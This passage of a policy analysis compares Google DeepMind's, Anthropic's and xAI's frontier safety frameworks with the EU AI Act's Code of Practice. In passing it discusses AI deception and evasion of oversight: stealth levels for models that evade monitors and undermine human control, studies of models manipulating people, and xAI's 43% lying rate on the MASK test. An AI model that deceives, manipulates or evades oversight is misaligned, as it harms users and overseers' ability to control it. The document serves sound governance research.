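The new levels do not help Google meet another of the Code's rules, which requires a company to define at least one tier its model has not yet reached. Google has one critical level for CBRN and added the tracked level below it, so if a Gemini model reached the critical level, the published framework would have no higher tier. This could soon matter, since Google had already decided by August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached its biological threshold.

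Google's levels also became harder to measure after the Code came out, although the Code requires measurable tiers. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reached one cyber level if it cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. It reached the first AI research level if it sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Google removed both figures in version 3.0. A model now reaches the cyber level if it provides "sufficient uplift" for additional harm "at severe scale". Google may have given the AI Office more precise definitions, but the published ones are now further from what the Code requires.

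### Wording from the Code in version 3.0

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, crediting collaboration with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practices. But several passages in version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) are very close to the Code's safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues and have no equivalent in version 2.0.

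| Subject | The Code | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When to reassess the policy early | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy or the company's adherence is "materially undermined" | The same two phrases |
| Repeating risk assessments | No need to duplicate parts that are "still appropriate" | No need to repeat steps if an earlier assessment is "still appropriate" |
| Outside influence on decisions | A description of any input from "external actors, including governments" | Google may engage "external actors, including governments" |
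| Evidence about a risk | Model-independent information and post-market monitoring | The same two terms |

Google also used the Act's term "systemic risk" in version 3.0's section on updates, where version 3.1 has "significant and severe risk". California's governor signed SB 53 a week after version 3.0 came out, so that law is an unlikely source for these phrases. Google very probably had the Code in mind when it wrote version 3.0.

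Google may not have followed the Code fully, despite the similar wording. For example, the Code requires a signatory to describe *how* governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, but Google wrote only that it may engage them "where appropriate".

Version 3.0 changed some of Google's commitments. In version 2.0, Google had warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protocols. It removed this warning in version 3.0, as one would expect of a company that had just signed the Code, because a signatory's duties don't depend on what its rivals do.

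But when Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may now consider the protections on other companies' models. If equally capable models are already available with few protections, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate the harm one release would cause, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. OpenAI's policy has a similar provision, and the Code makes no exception for either.

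Google also dropped a sentence saying that it might pause deployment or further development until it had adequate protections. Instead, version 3.0 lists conditions under which a model's risk counts as acceptable. This is closer to the Code's approach, though for misuse risks Google requires the deployment protections only before an external release, not for further development.

### Harmful manipulation

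The new level for harmful manipulation is the most visible addition in version 3.0. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to change their beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably cause additional severe harm. Like the Code's definition, and unlike OpenAI's later one, Google's definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour. It also allows for influence that builds up over a conversation.

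Flynn and colleagues said the level built on Google's research into the mechanisms of manipulation by generative AI. That explanation is plausible because such research takes time and Google had already written in version 2.0 that it might add new risk domains. The Code is also a plausible cause, since Google introduced the level less than eight weeks after saying it would sign. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its policy that April, so there was no general industry trend towards covering it.

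The two explanations are compatible. Google's research may have given it something to add to the policy, while the Code gave it a reason to add it that September. If Google had been acting only on its research, it could have studied manipulation for another year before setting a level, especially since it calls the research "nascent" and the level exploratory.

An experiment on manipulation that Google DeepMind (2026) published in March 2026 gives some evidence of work beyond the policy text. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned participants to no AI, an AI model explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI model without such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested whether participants' behaviour had changed. This design let them study both how effective a model is at manipulation and how prone it is to manipulate.

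Google connected the study to its new level, and the Code lists human-participant studies among its methods. But a published study is not the same as a release test, and the level does not set a score in such an experiment at which Google would hold back a model. Google classes the level as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate others. A model that manipulated its users without being told to would be harder to classify, even though the study looked for this tendency.

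### The April 2026 revision

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a team member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the revision a "meaningful improvement", particularly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. It gives the writer's personal view, not GovAI's. Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter, gave feedback on the assessment.

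Version 3.1 divides risk management into five steps:

1. Risk identification: Google looks for risks that could be significant or severe.
2. Inherent risk assessment: it compares the model's abilities with the critical and tracked levels, without counting protections.
3. Risk mitigation: it applies security measures and safeguards on the model's use.
4. Residual risk assessment: it estimates what risk remains.
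5. Risk acceptance determination: it decides whether that risk is acceptable.

The last of these has almost the same name as the Code's Commitment 4, "systemic risk acceptance determination", but version 3.0 already had an "acceptance determination". That version's process of identification, analysis, determination and mitigation also matched the Code's four steps in the same order. According to GovAI's assessment, many of the elements are older than the new structure. The April version therefore explains an existing process more clearly, and any influence the Code had on that process had already appeared in September.

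Google changed the rule for new versions of a released model more substantially. In version 3.0, it promised another risk assessment if the new version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the improvement could "materially undermine" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The added condition is close to the Code's wording but means that fewer new versions require a full assessment. Google decides which ones do by looking at the model's size, origin, input and output types, and benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its early warning tests.

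This check is mostly about capability, but the Code also covers changes in a model's tendencies and access to tools. If a new version of Gemini scored the same as its predecessor but was more inclined to deceive users, Google's check might not trigger a new assessment. The gap is smaller for models at the new tracked level for stealth, because Google periodically reassesses them and may consider their tendencies.

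That level applies when a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Version 2.0 had almost the same definition, under the name Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, so Google didn't take the idea from the Code's final text.

The consequences of reaching the level are new. In version 3.0, Google called its levels for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) illustrative and said it attached no explicit acceptance criteria to them. This was hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires acceptance criteria for loss of control. Version 3.1 closes much of that gap by requiring Google, once a model reaches the level, to judge the remaining risk acceptable before an external release or a high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. The Code is a good explanation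 for this change, but so is SB 53, which had taken effect in January, covers models that evade control, and requires frameworks to address internal use.

Google also moved the level from "critical" to "tracked", so a model that reaches it does not need a safety case. It removed the second instrumental reasoning level, which covered models whose attempts to undermine control might go undetected even by a monitor reading their reasoning. The GovAI team member considers the stealth level arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but finds its definition vague and sees no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it.

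### Security Level 2+

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) presented version 2.0 of the framework as a step towards stronger security protocols. For CBRN and cyber risks, version 2.0 recommended security roughly equal to level 2 on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, uses to rank protections by the attackers they should withstand. Version 3.0 kept this level and also applied it to manipulation.

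Google raised all three to "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1. The addition is meant to protect models against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, the same two kinds of attacker the Code requires signatories to plan for. Google's examples include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. Some of these also appear in the Code.

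Google's explanations for its recommended security levels make the Code a more likely cause of the increase. In version 3.0, Google argued that people seeking help with CBRN weapons were unlikely to be capable of stealing a model, and that strong security for cyber models would probably hold back innovation too much. In version 3.1, it repeated these arguments almost word for word and added the risk of unauthorised modification, even though it recommended a higher level. If Google had raised the level because it had reassessed the threat, its explanations would probably have changed too.

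Google's standard is still narrower than the Code's. Google recommends Level 2+ for models that reach a critical misuse level, while the Code's security commitment covers nearly every model with systemic risk. Google can also accept weaker security if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks.

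It is also unclear whether Google had to do much to meet the new standard, since Level 2+ may partly describe protections it already had. Google wrote in both earlier versions that its actual security might commonly exceed the recommended levels, and in version 3.1 it includes background checks and access restrictions among its baseline controls.

### Who is responsible

In the three-sentence governance section of version 3.1, Google writes that it has a comprehensive internal structure, that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures. The phrase about all levels of the organisation also appears in the Code's Commitment 8, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition. The next table compares the section with the four responsibilities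 in Measure 8.1 and the arrangements in version 2.0.

| Responsibility | Version 2.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework | "Appropriate oversight" through escalation, with no body named |
| Ownership | Bodies such as three named councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Responsibilities allocated, with no holder named |
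| Support and monitoring | No separate role | Legal, compliance and safety reviews, with nothing on their independence from product teams |
| Assurance | None described | Unnamed corporate bodies review the yearly assessment |

Before the Code, Google told the public more about who made decisions than it does now. Version 2.0 named the AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced the names with phrases such as "the appropriate governance function", and version 3.1 did not restore them. The law firm BCLP notes that the Code suggests oversight by senior management where appropriate, but Google's text does not specify how senior the overseers are.

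The GovAI team member likewise finds the section thin. It does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. A signatory's Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and three sentences that name no office would hardly satisfy that requirement. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller version. If so, the public can learn from the section added in April that Google has allocated responsibility, but not how.

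Version 3.1 also contains no forecast of when Google will pass its next level, although the Code requires one in the full Framework. Google does not mention Model Reports or deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Its promise to share information with governments is nearly the same as in version 2.0. Google "aims" to do so if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under the Code, it must send the AI Office a report on every covered model, including those it considers safe.

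The GovAI team member welcomes the fact that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently has no separate compliance document. A single policy makes it easier to see what Google has promised. But the published text doesn't mark anything as an EU obligation, so it is a poor guide to what Google does specifically for the EU.

### Outside tests and Gemini releases

Google's published commitments on outside testing have changed little. In version 2.0, it said it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise. In version 3.1, it reviews external evaluations "as appropriate" and involves outside experts "as needed", a phrase already in version 2.0. The GovAI team member criticises this wording for not specifying when outsiders would take part, what role they would have or what information they would receive, and notes that Anthropic has committed to external review of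 its risk reports under certain conditions.

In version 3.0, Google now involves external parties "where required or appropriate", instead of only "where appropriate". This small change may acknowledge the Code's rule on independent testing, but Google does not specify who might require external involvement.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main test of Google's earlier conduct. In their statement published with the European Commission's text, the drafters of the safety chapter named it as an example of a model that the Act's systemic-risk duties cover. Campos also criticized Google for publishing a system card for Gemini 2.5 late.

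Version 2.0 of Google's policy, in force that spring, required a model at a critical level to have its safety case approved only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google could release a preview or experimental version before that approval. Version 3.0 extended the review to external deployments in general, and version 3.1 requires a capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google may skip this assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The change brings its policy closer to the Code, which requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

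Google has until August 2027 to bring Gemini 2.5 Pro into compliance with the Act, but its newer models have no grace period. For these newer models, Google DeepMind publishes safety reports with full evaluation results and mitigation plans, and model cards that summarise them. Its overview page lists Gemini 3 Pro as one of the models covered. A safety report is more useful to outsiders than a model card alone, but Google's framework still does not commit it to publishing either document by the day of release.

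These reports are also weak evidence of the Code's effect by themselves, because system cards predate the Code and California's SB 53 now requires a public report at release. Results from manipulation tests would be better evidence, because California does not require them. The strongest evidence would be a Gemini release that Google delayed or restricted because of such a test, but Google's announcements of its framework revisions do not describe one.

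## Anthropic

Of the Code's signatories, Anthropic was the best placed to adopt it without changing much. It published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund count these policies among the foundations of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the required Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". Any duty in the Code that was new to Anthropic was therefore probably new to most of the industry.

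### The scaling policy before the Code

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight weeks before the Commission published the Code. It paired dangerous capabilities with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the safeguards of the next level. ASL-3, for example, combines limits on who can use a model, automatic filters on its inputs and outputs, and stronger security. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards ready in time. This pledge resembled the Code's rule that a company may proceed only if it finds a model's risks acceptable.

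In October 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason in writing. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had therefore disclosed lapses voluntarily before the Code required signatories to keep a yearly record of departures from the Framework.

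Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was weaker than the Code on insider threats, because version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic cited this change as an example of why safety policies need to be flexible.

Another footnote weakened the pledge to pause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had reserved this option for an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened it.

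*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Even the leading policy therefore had large gaps by the standards of those industries. The score doesn't measure compliance with the Code, which uses different criteria.

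### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) presented it as a response to SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic called the document its compliance framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and did not mention the EU.

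According to the announcement, the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. It sets out risk tiers, safeguards, and how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic says much of this evolved from practices it had followed for years. The tiers for cyber offence were new compared with version 2.2, but SB 53 also covers cyberattacks, so their addition isn't specific evidence of the Code's influence.

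By July 2026, Anthropic was listing harmful manipulation as a fourth risk covered by its framework, and it had probably been doing so for months. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the framework's changelog. According to the entry for 2 March 2026, Anthropic revised its tiers "across all four systemic risk categories". "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, whereas California's SB 53 refers to catastrophic risk. Since Anthropic was revising existing tiers, the December version probably had a manipulation tier too, which the announcement left out because it was about the California law.

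The Code is by far the best explanation for Anthropic's addition of manipulation tiers. Anthropic had considered manipulation for its scaling policy but left it out, and the policy still has no threshold for it. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation. Anthropic also seems to have gone further than OpenAI, whose public framework has no manipulation tiers. But neither the changelog nor Anthropic's descriptions of the framework mention a release that depended on a manipulation tier.

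As with OpenAI's framework, the AI Office may have received a European version before the public one appeared.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta did not sign the Code, so its inclusion suggests that binding law explains much of the trend. The institute also says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

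### Version 3.0 and the Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a substantially different version 3.0. It argued that the danger from AI depends on all the leading developers, and that if it slowed down alone to add safeguards, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

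The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only an industry recommendation, and Anthropic will adopt protections like these only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try hard to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

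Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. However, it stopped promising, even implicitly, to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. To compensate, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead with them.

The Risk Reports overlap with the Code's Model Reports, but they work differently.

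| | Anthropic's Risk Reports | The Code's Model Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All public models, plus internal ones that could add significant risk | One covered model per report |
| Readers | The public, with redactions; many staff can read the full text | The AI Office; only national security law justifies redactions |
| Timing | Every three to six months | By release, then normally every six months for the most capable models |
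| Outside scrutiny | Review of the report under certain conditions | Independent tests of the model, with two exceptions |

Anthropic probably did not introduce Risk Reports because of the Code. OpenAI and Google have the same duty to write Model Reports, yet Williams and Freund found no other leading developer that had published a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic's reports also have predecessors. According to the references in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk that Anthropic produced in summer 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. The Code may have made public reports easier to produce, because Anthropic needed much of the same analysis for the AI Office.

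The conditions for outside review were narrow at first. Version 3.0 required a review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. A model counted as highly capable if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. The reviewer judged, among other things, whether the redactions changed the report's conclusions.

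In April, Anthropic expanded the role of external review in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect members of the company's board, request a review and approve the reviewer. In May, METR published a review of the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. But a review of the company's reasoning does not replace the outside tests of the model that the Code calls for.

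Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds for automated AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower of two thresholds, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold, along with the duty to show how it had reduced the risks from a model that reached it. It kept only the higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

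The Code requires risk tiers for loss of control, but lets a company move them as long as it can justify the result and records the change. Anthropic revised the automated research tier in its compliance framework twice in less than seven weeks, on 8 June and 24 July 2026.

### Two documents instead of one

The rewrite left the scaling policy further from the Code than it had been when Anthropic signed.

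| The Code's specified risks | Scaling policy 2.2, May 2025 | Scaling policy 3.0, February 2026 | Compliance framework, as described in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Covered | Chemical and biological weapons only | Covered |
| Cyber offence | Under assessment, no threshold | References removed | Covered |
| Loss of control | Two thresholds for automated AI research | One threshold for automated research and one for high-stakes sabotage | Covered |
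| Harmful manipulation | Left out | Left out | Covered |

Version 3.0 does not explain why Anthropic removed nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer have thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic may also have removed them partly because the compliance framework already covered them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company wants to focus on its most central measures against catastrophic risks and will use separate documents where regulation "exceed[s] or differ[s]" from the policy. In its December announcement, Anthropic added that the scaling policy should reflect its view of what best practice should be, even where that exceeds or departs from the law.

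GovAI's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says this does not require two documents, but leaves the reasons to an earlier post. Anthropic's case shows one drawback of separating them. The law attaches consequences to the compliance framework, but the best-known promises are in the scaling policy. Someone who read only one of the documents would get an incomplete picture of what the company does about, say, cyberattacks.

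Anthropic's announcement also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments. Just over two months later, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause and published a long explanation. The pledge was its most demanding promise, but it was in a document that Anthropic had deliberately kept separate from the framework it had designated for complying with the law. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the pledge had been in that framework, because a company may change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

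A good argument for Anthropic's separate voluntary document is that legal liability discourages ambitious wording, as the cautious language on outside testing in OpenAI's legal document may show. If Anthropic had to put everything in one enforceable document, its lawyers might have removed the most candid parts, such as the admission that it may go ahead while risk across the industry is too high. A voluntary document can also include practices that no law yet requires.

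The two documents still influence each other. Their version histories suggest that the compliance framework often follows the scaling policy:

| Date in 2026 | Scaling policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 3.0: rewrite | |
| 2 March | | 1.1: tiers revised for all four risks |
| 2 April | 3.1: clearer automated research threshold | |
| 29 April | 3.2: more outside review | |
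| 26 May | 3.3: revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | |
| 8 June | | 1.2: the same threshold and the automated research tier revised |
| 24 July | 3.4 already in existence | 2: automated research tier aligned with 3.4 |

For the risks that both documents cover, Anthropic therefore seems to set its thresholds largely through its own policy and then update the compliance framework. That weakens the claim that the Code changed how Anthropic manages risks from biological weapons or automated research. The claim is stronger for manipulation, which only the compliance framework covers. Cyber offence has been in a similar position since February, though SB 53 is partly responsible for that change.

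Outsiders can't check the compliance framework's history as easily as the scaling policy's. Anthropic's website offers every version of the scaling policy, with marked-up changes for most recent updates. *Silent Revision* reports that versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 of the compliance framework were no longer on the portal that hosts it. The March entry has only one sentence about a change to every risk's tiers, and without the old text a reader can't tell whether Anthropic made them stricter or looser.

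### Unacceptable risk after the pledge

When Anthropic signed the Code, the rule against proceeding at unacceptable risk added little to what the company had already pledged. The rule has added more since February 2026, because Anthropic's policy now lets the company justify proceeding partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies on this "marginal risk" argument.

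Suppose Anthropic develops a model that could help experts create a new pathogen, and a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Under the scaling policy, Anthropic could report that the overall risk was unacceptably high but justify releasing its model because it added little to that risk. The Code would allow the release only if Anthropic found the risks from its own model acceptable, regardless of what the competitor had done.

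So the Code still binds Anthropic to a commitment that the company has dropped from its own policy. How much this restrains Anthropic depends on the definition of "acceptable", which the Code leaves to the company. Anthropic could also reach the same result by reasoning that a pathogen expert would use the competitor's model anyway, and so estimating a low probability of harm from its own. The AI Office could challenge that reasoning, and since August 2026 it has been able to back a challenge with fines. Anthropic could withdraw from the Code, but it would still have its duties under Article 55.

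The Code also recreates the incentive Anthropic complained about, because a company can continue if it finds a risk just acceptable but must stop or change course if it admits the risk is unacceptable. Public Risk Reports could make this judgement harder to distort. If Anthropic told the public that a model's risks were too high but told the AI Office that they were acceptable, officials could ask it to explain the difference.

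Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old pledge, given the exception for competitors' conduct. The pledge's removal still concerned them, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

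When Anthropic published version 3.0, OpenAI and Google had been signatories to the Code for about half a year, and the Code's rule on acceptable risk applied to them too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Anthropic apparently did not expect the Code to hold its competitors to a standard high enough to make its own pledge practical. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, the company should therefore push harder for strong regulation.

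### Claude Mythos Preview and the Commission

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Launch partners in its Project Glasswing programme could use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic later extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model was a difficult case for the Code because its main danger was cyber offence, which Anthropic had just removed from its scaling policy, and because Anthropic was not offering it in the EU.

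Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 17 April that Anthropic had committed to the Code and was therefore obliged to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026).

The Code's text supports part of this. The Framework covers all of a signatory's models with systemic risk, and risk assessment starts during training, before anyone knows where the company will sell the model. Cyberattacks also cross borders, so a model available only in America could still endanger a European bank. But the Model Report is due only when a company puts a model on the market. If Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the EU market, the Code could require it to assess the model's risks but not to give officials a full report.

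The Commission is known only to have received a briefing. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reports that Commission representatives met the company and heard technical details of the model's cyber capabilities and risks. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said on 4 May that the Commission was assessing what the model might mean for EU policies and legislation, but he did not mention a Model Report.

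Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that EU officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to learn about Mythos's capabilities and ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU. The article relies on unnamed people, who said the plans were not final. Planning a trip to gather basic information suggests that the Commission did not have a full Model Report, though officials might have had questions even after reading one.

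The request for access went beyond the Code, which doesn't oblige a company to offer its models in Europe. The Commission also couldn't yet compel Anthropic to answer questions or allow testing of the model, because its enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. The talks in April and May therefore depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and reports of the talks don't describe any agreement on access or change to the model's safeguards.

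The Code gave Regnier a public commitment to cite, but the Commission would probably have sought talks about Mythos Preview without one, given the possible threat to European banks. The limited release is also weak evidence of the Code's effect. It matches one of the Code's suggested safeguards, releasing a model to vetted users first, but Anthropic was already planning access controls for risky uses in October 2024. In its account of Project Glasswing, Anthropic describes the restriction as a way to give defenders the model and does not mention the Code.

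## xAI, which signed only the safety chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, signed with a much thinner safety policy than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In spring 2025 that policy was still an unfinished draft. Improvements at xAI should therefore be easier to spot, although several pressures on the company coincided that summer.

### From a draft to a signature

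xAI is listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so it owed a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It posted a draft that month, but it applied only to future models "not currently in development". The company promised an updated version within three months and missed that deadline too, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported for TechCrunch on 13 May.

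xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention the incident in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI also released the model without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune on 17 July in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. By the end of the month xAI had announced that it would sign the safety chapter. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, it published a finished Risk Management Framework and a model card for Grok 4.

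The AI Act didn't require xAI to move this quickly on Grok 4, which, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, has until August 2027 to comply. Newer models had no grace period, and xAI dated its next model card, for Grok Code Fast 1, six days after the framework.

### The two chapters xAI rejected

xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an overreach (The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

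Although xAI did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it must still meet the duties on those subjects in Article 53 of the AI Act, which include publishing a summary of its training content. The European Commission expects the company to show compliance through "alternative adequate means".

xAI's public disclosures on training data are thin. In December 2025 it published a statement under a Californian law, AB 2013, which lists broad sources such as public internet data, third parties and users, and puts the total at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). xAI asserts that it has the necessary rights but names no dataset or supplier. A publisher could not tell from this whether xAI had used its work. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index of AI developers, gives the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires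 data.

### The draft and the August framework

The table compares xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) with xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of 20 August.

| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Framework, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for misuse | Placeholders for six benchmarks, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a virology test | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
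| Thresholds for loss of control | Placeholders for lying, power-seeking and similar traits | Lying in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on one test |
| Risks | Malicious use (mainly CBRN and cyber) and loss of control | The same |
| Security | An intention to stop motivated thieves without state backing | A claim to have done so, plus measures against copying a model through its outputs |
| External evaluation | Outside teams "will" attack the safeguards | Outside cyber tests reported, but no general promise of outside testing |
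| Responsibility | For instance, one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control | Risk owners, with no areas given |
| Imminent threats | xAI would notify law enforcement immediately | xAI may notify law enforcement if it decides this is warranted |

The August text improved on the earlier version mainly because it applied to existing models and contained real numbers. It also described a working safeguard against biological and chemical weapons. With SecureBio, RAND and other specialist organisations, xAI had identified critical steps towards such a weapon, for example getting around controls on supplies or altering how easily a pathogen spreads. Automatic filters scan for conversations on these topics and block the answer. But xAI weakened several promises between the two versions, including those on outside testing and on contacting the authorities.

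xAI also changed what it measured. The draft's placeholders were for scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, whereas the limit of 1 in 20 concerns how often the finished product answers a restricted question. This is a useful check on the filters, but it doesn't show how much harm the model could do if someone got past them. The Code asks for tiers based on capabilities, including one that the model has not yet reached, and xAI published none.

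xAI's August framework did not cover harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. It also had no safety margins, no estimates of probability and severity, no forecast of future tiers, no protection against insiders, and no commitment to Model Reports or incident deadlines. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), published a week earlier, included a template that xAI could have started from. xAI's framework mentioned neither the Code nor the EU, though the company may have sent the AI Office a fuller version.

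### The limit on lying

The threshold for loss of control drew the sharpest criticism. It uses MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test honesty under pressure. Testers give the model a reason to lie, then ask separately what it believes, and count a lie if its first answer contradicts a consistently held belief. xAI would accept any rate of lying below 50 per cent. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 43 per cent.

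AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues disastrous goals its developers never intended. xAI argues that the test is relevant because a tendency to deceive could make loss of control more likely. That is reasonable, but a model could answer all the MASK questions honestly and still sabotage its developer's work in another setting, so passing the test gives little reassurance.

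A later change by xAI supports the critics. In August 2026 it reported results on a corrected version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9 per cent on it, whereas Grok 4.20 had scored 27 per cent on an earlier version. The models also differ, but much of what the old limit restricted was probably role-play. xAI does not seem to have chosen the limit to let Grok 4 pass, since the February draft already gave 50 per cent as its example.

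### A rewrite for California and one for Europe

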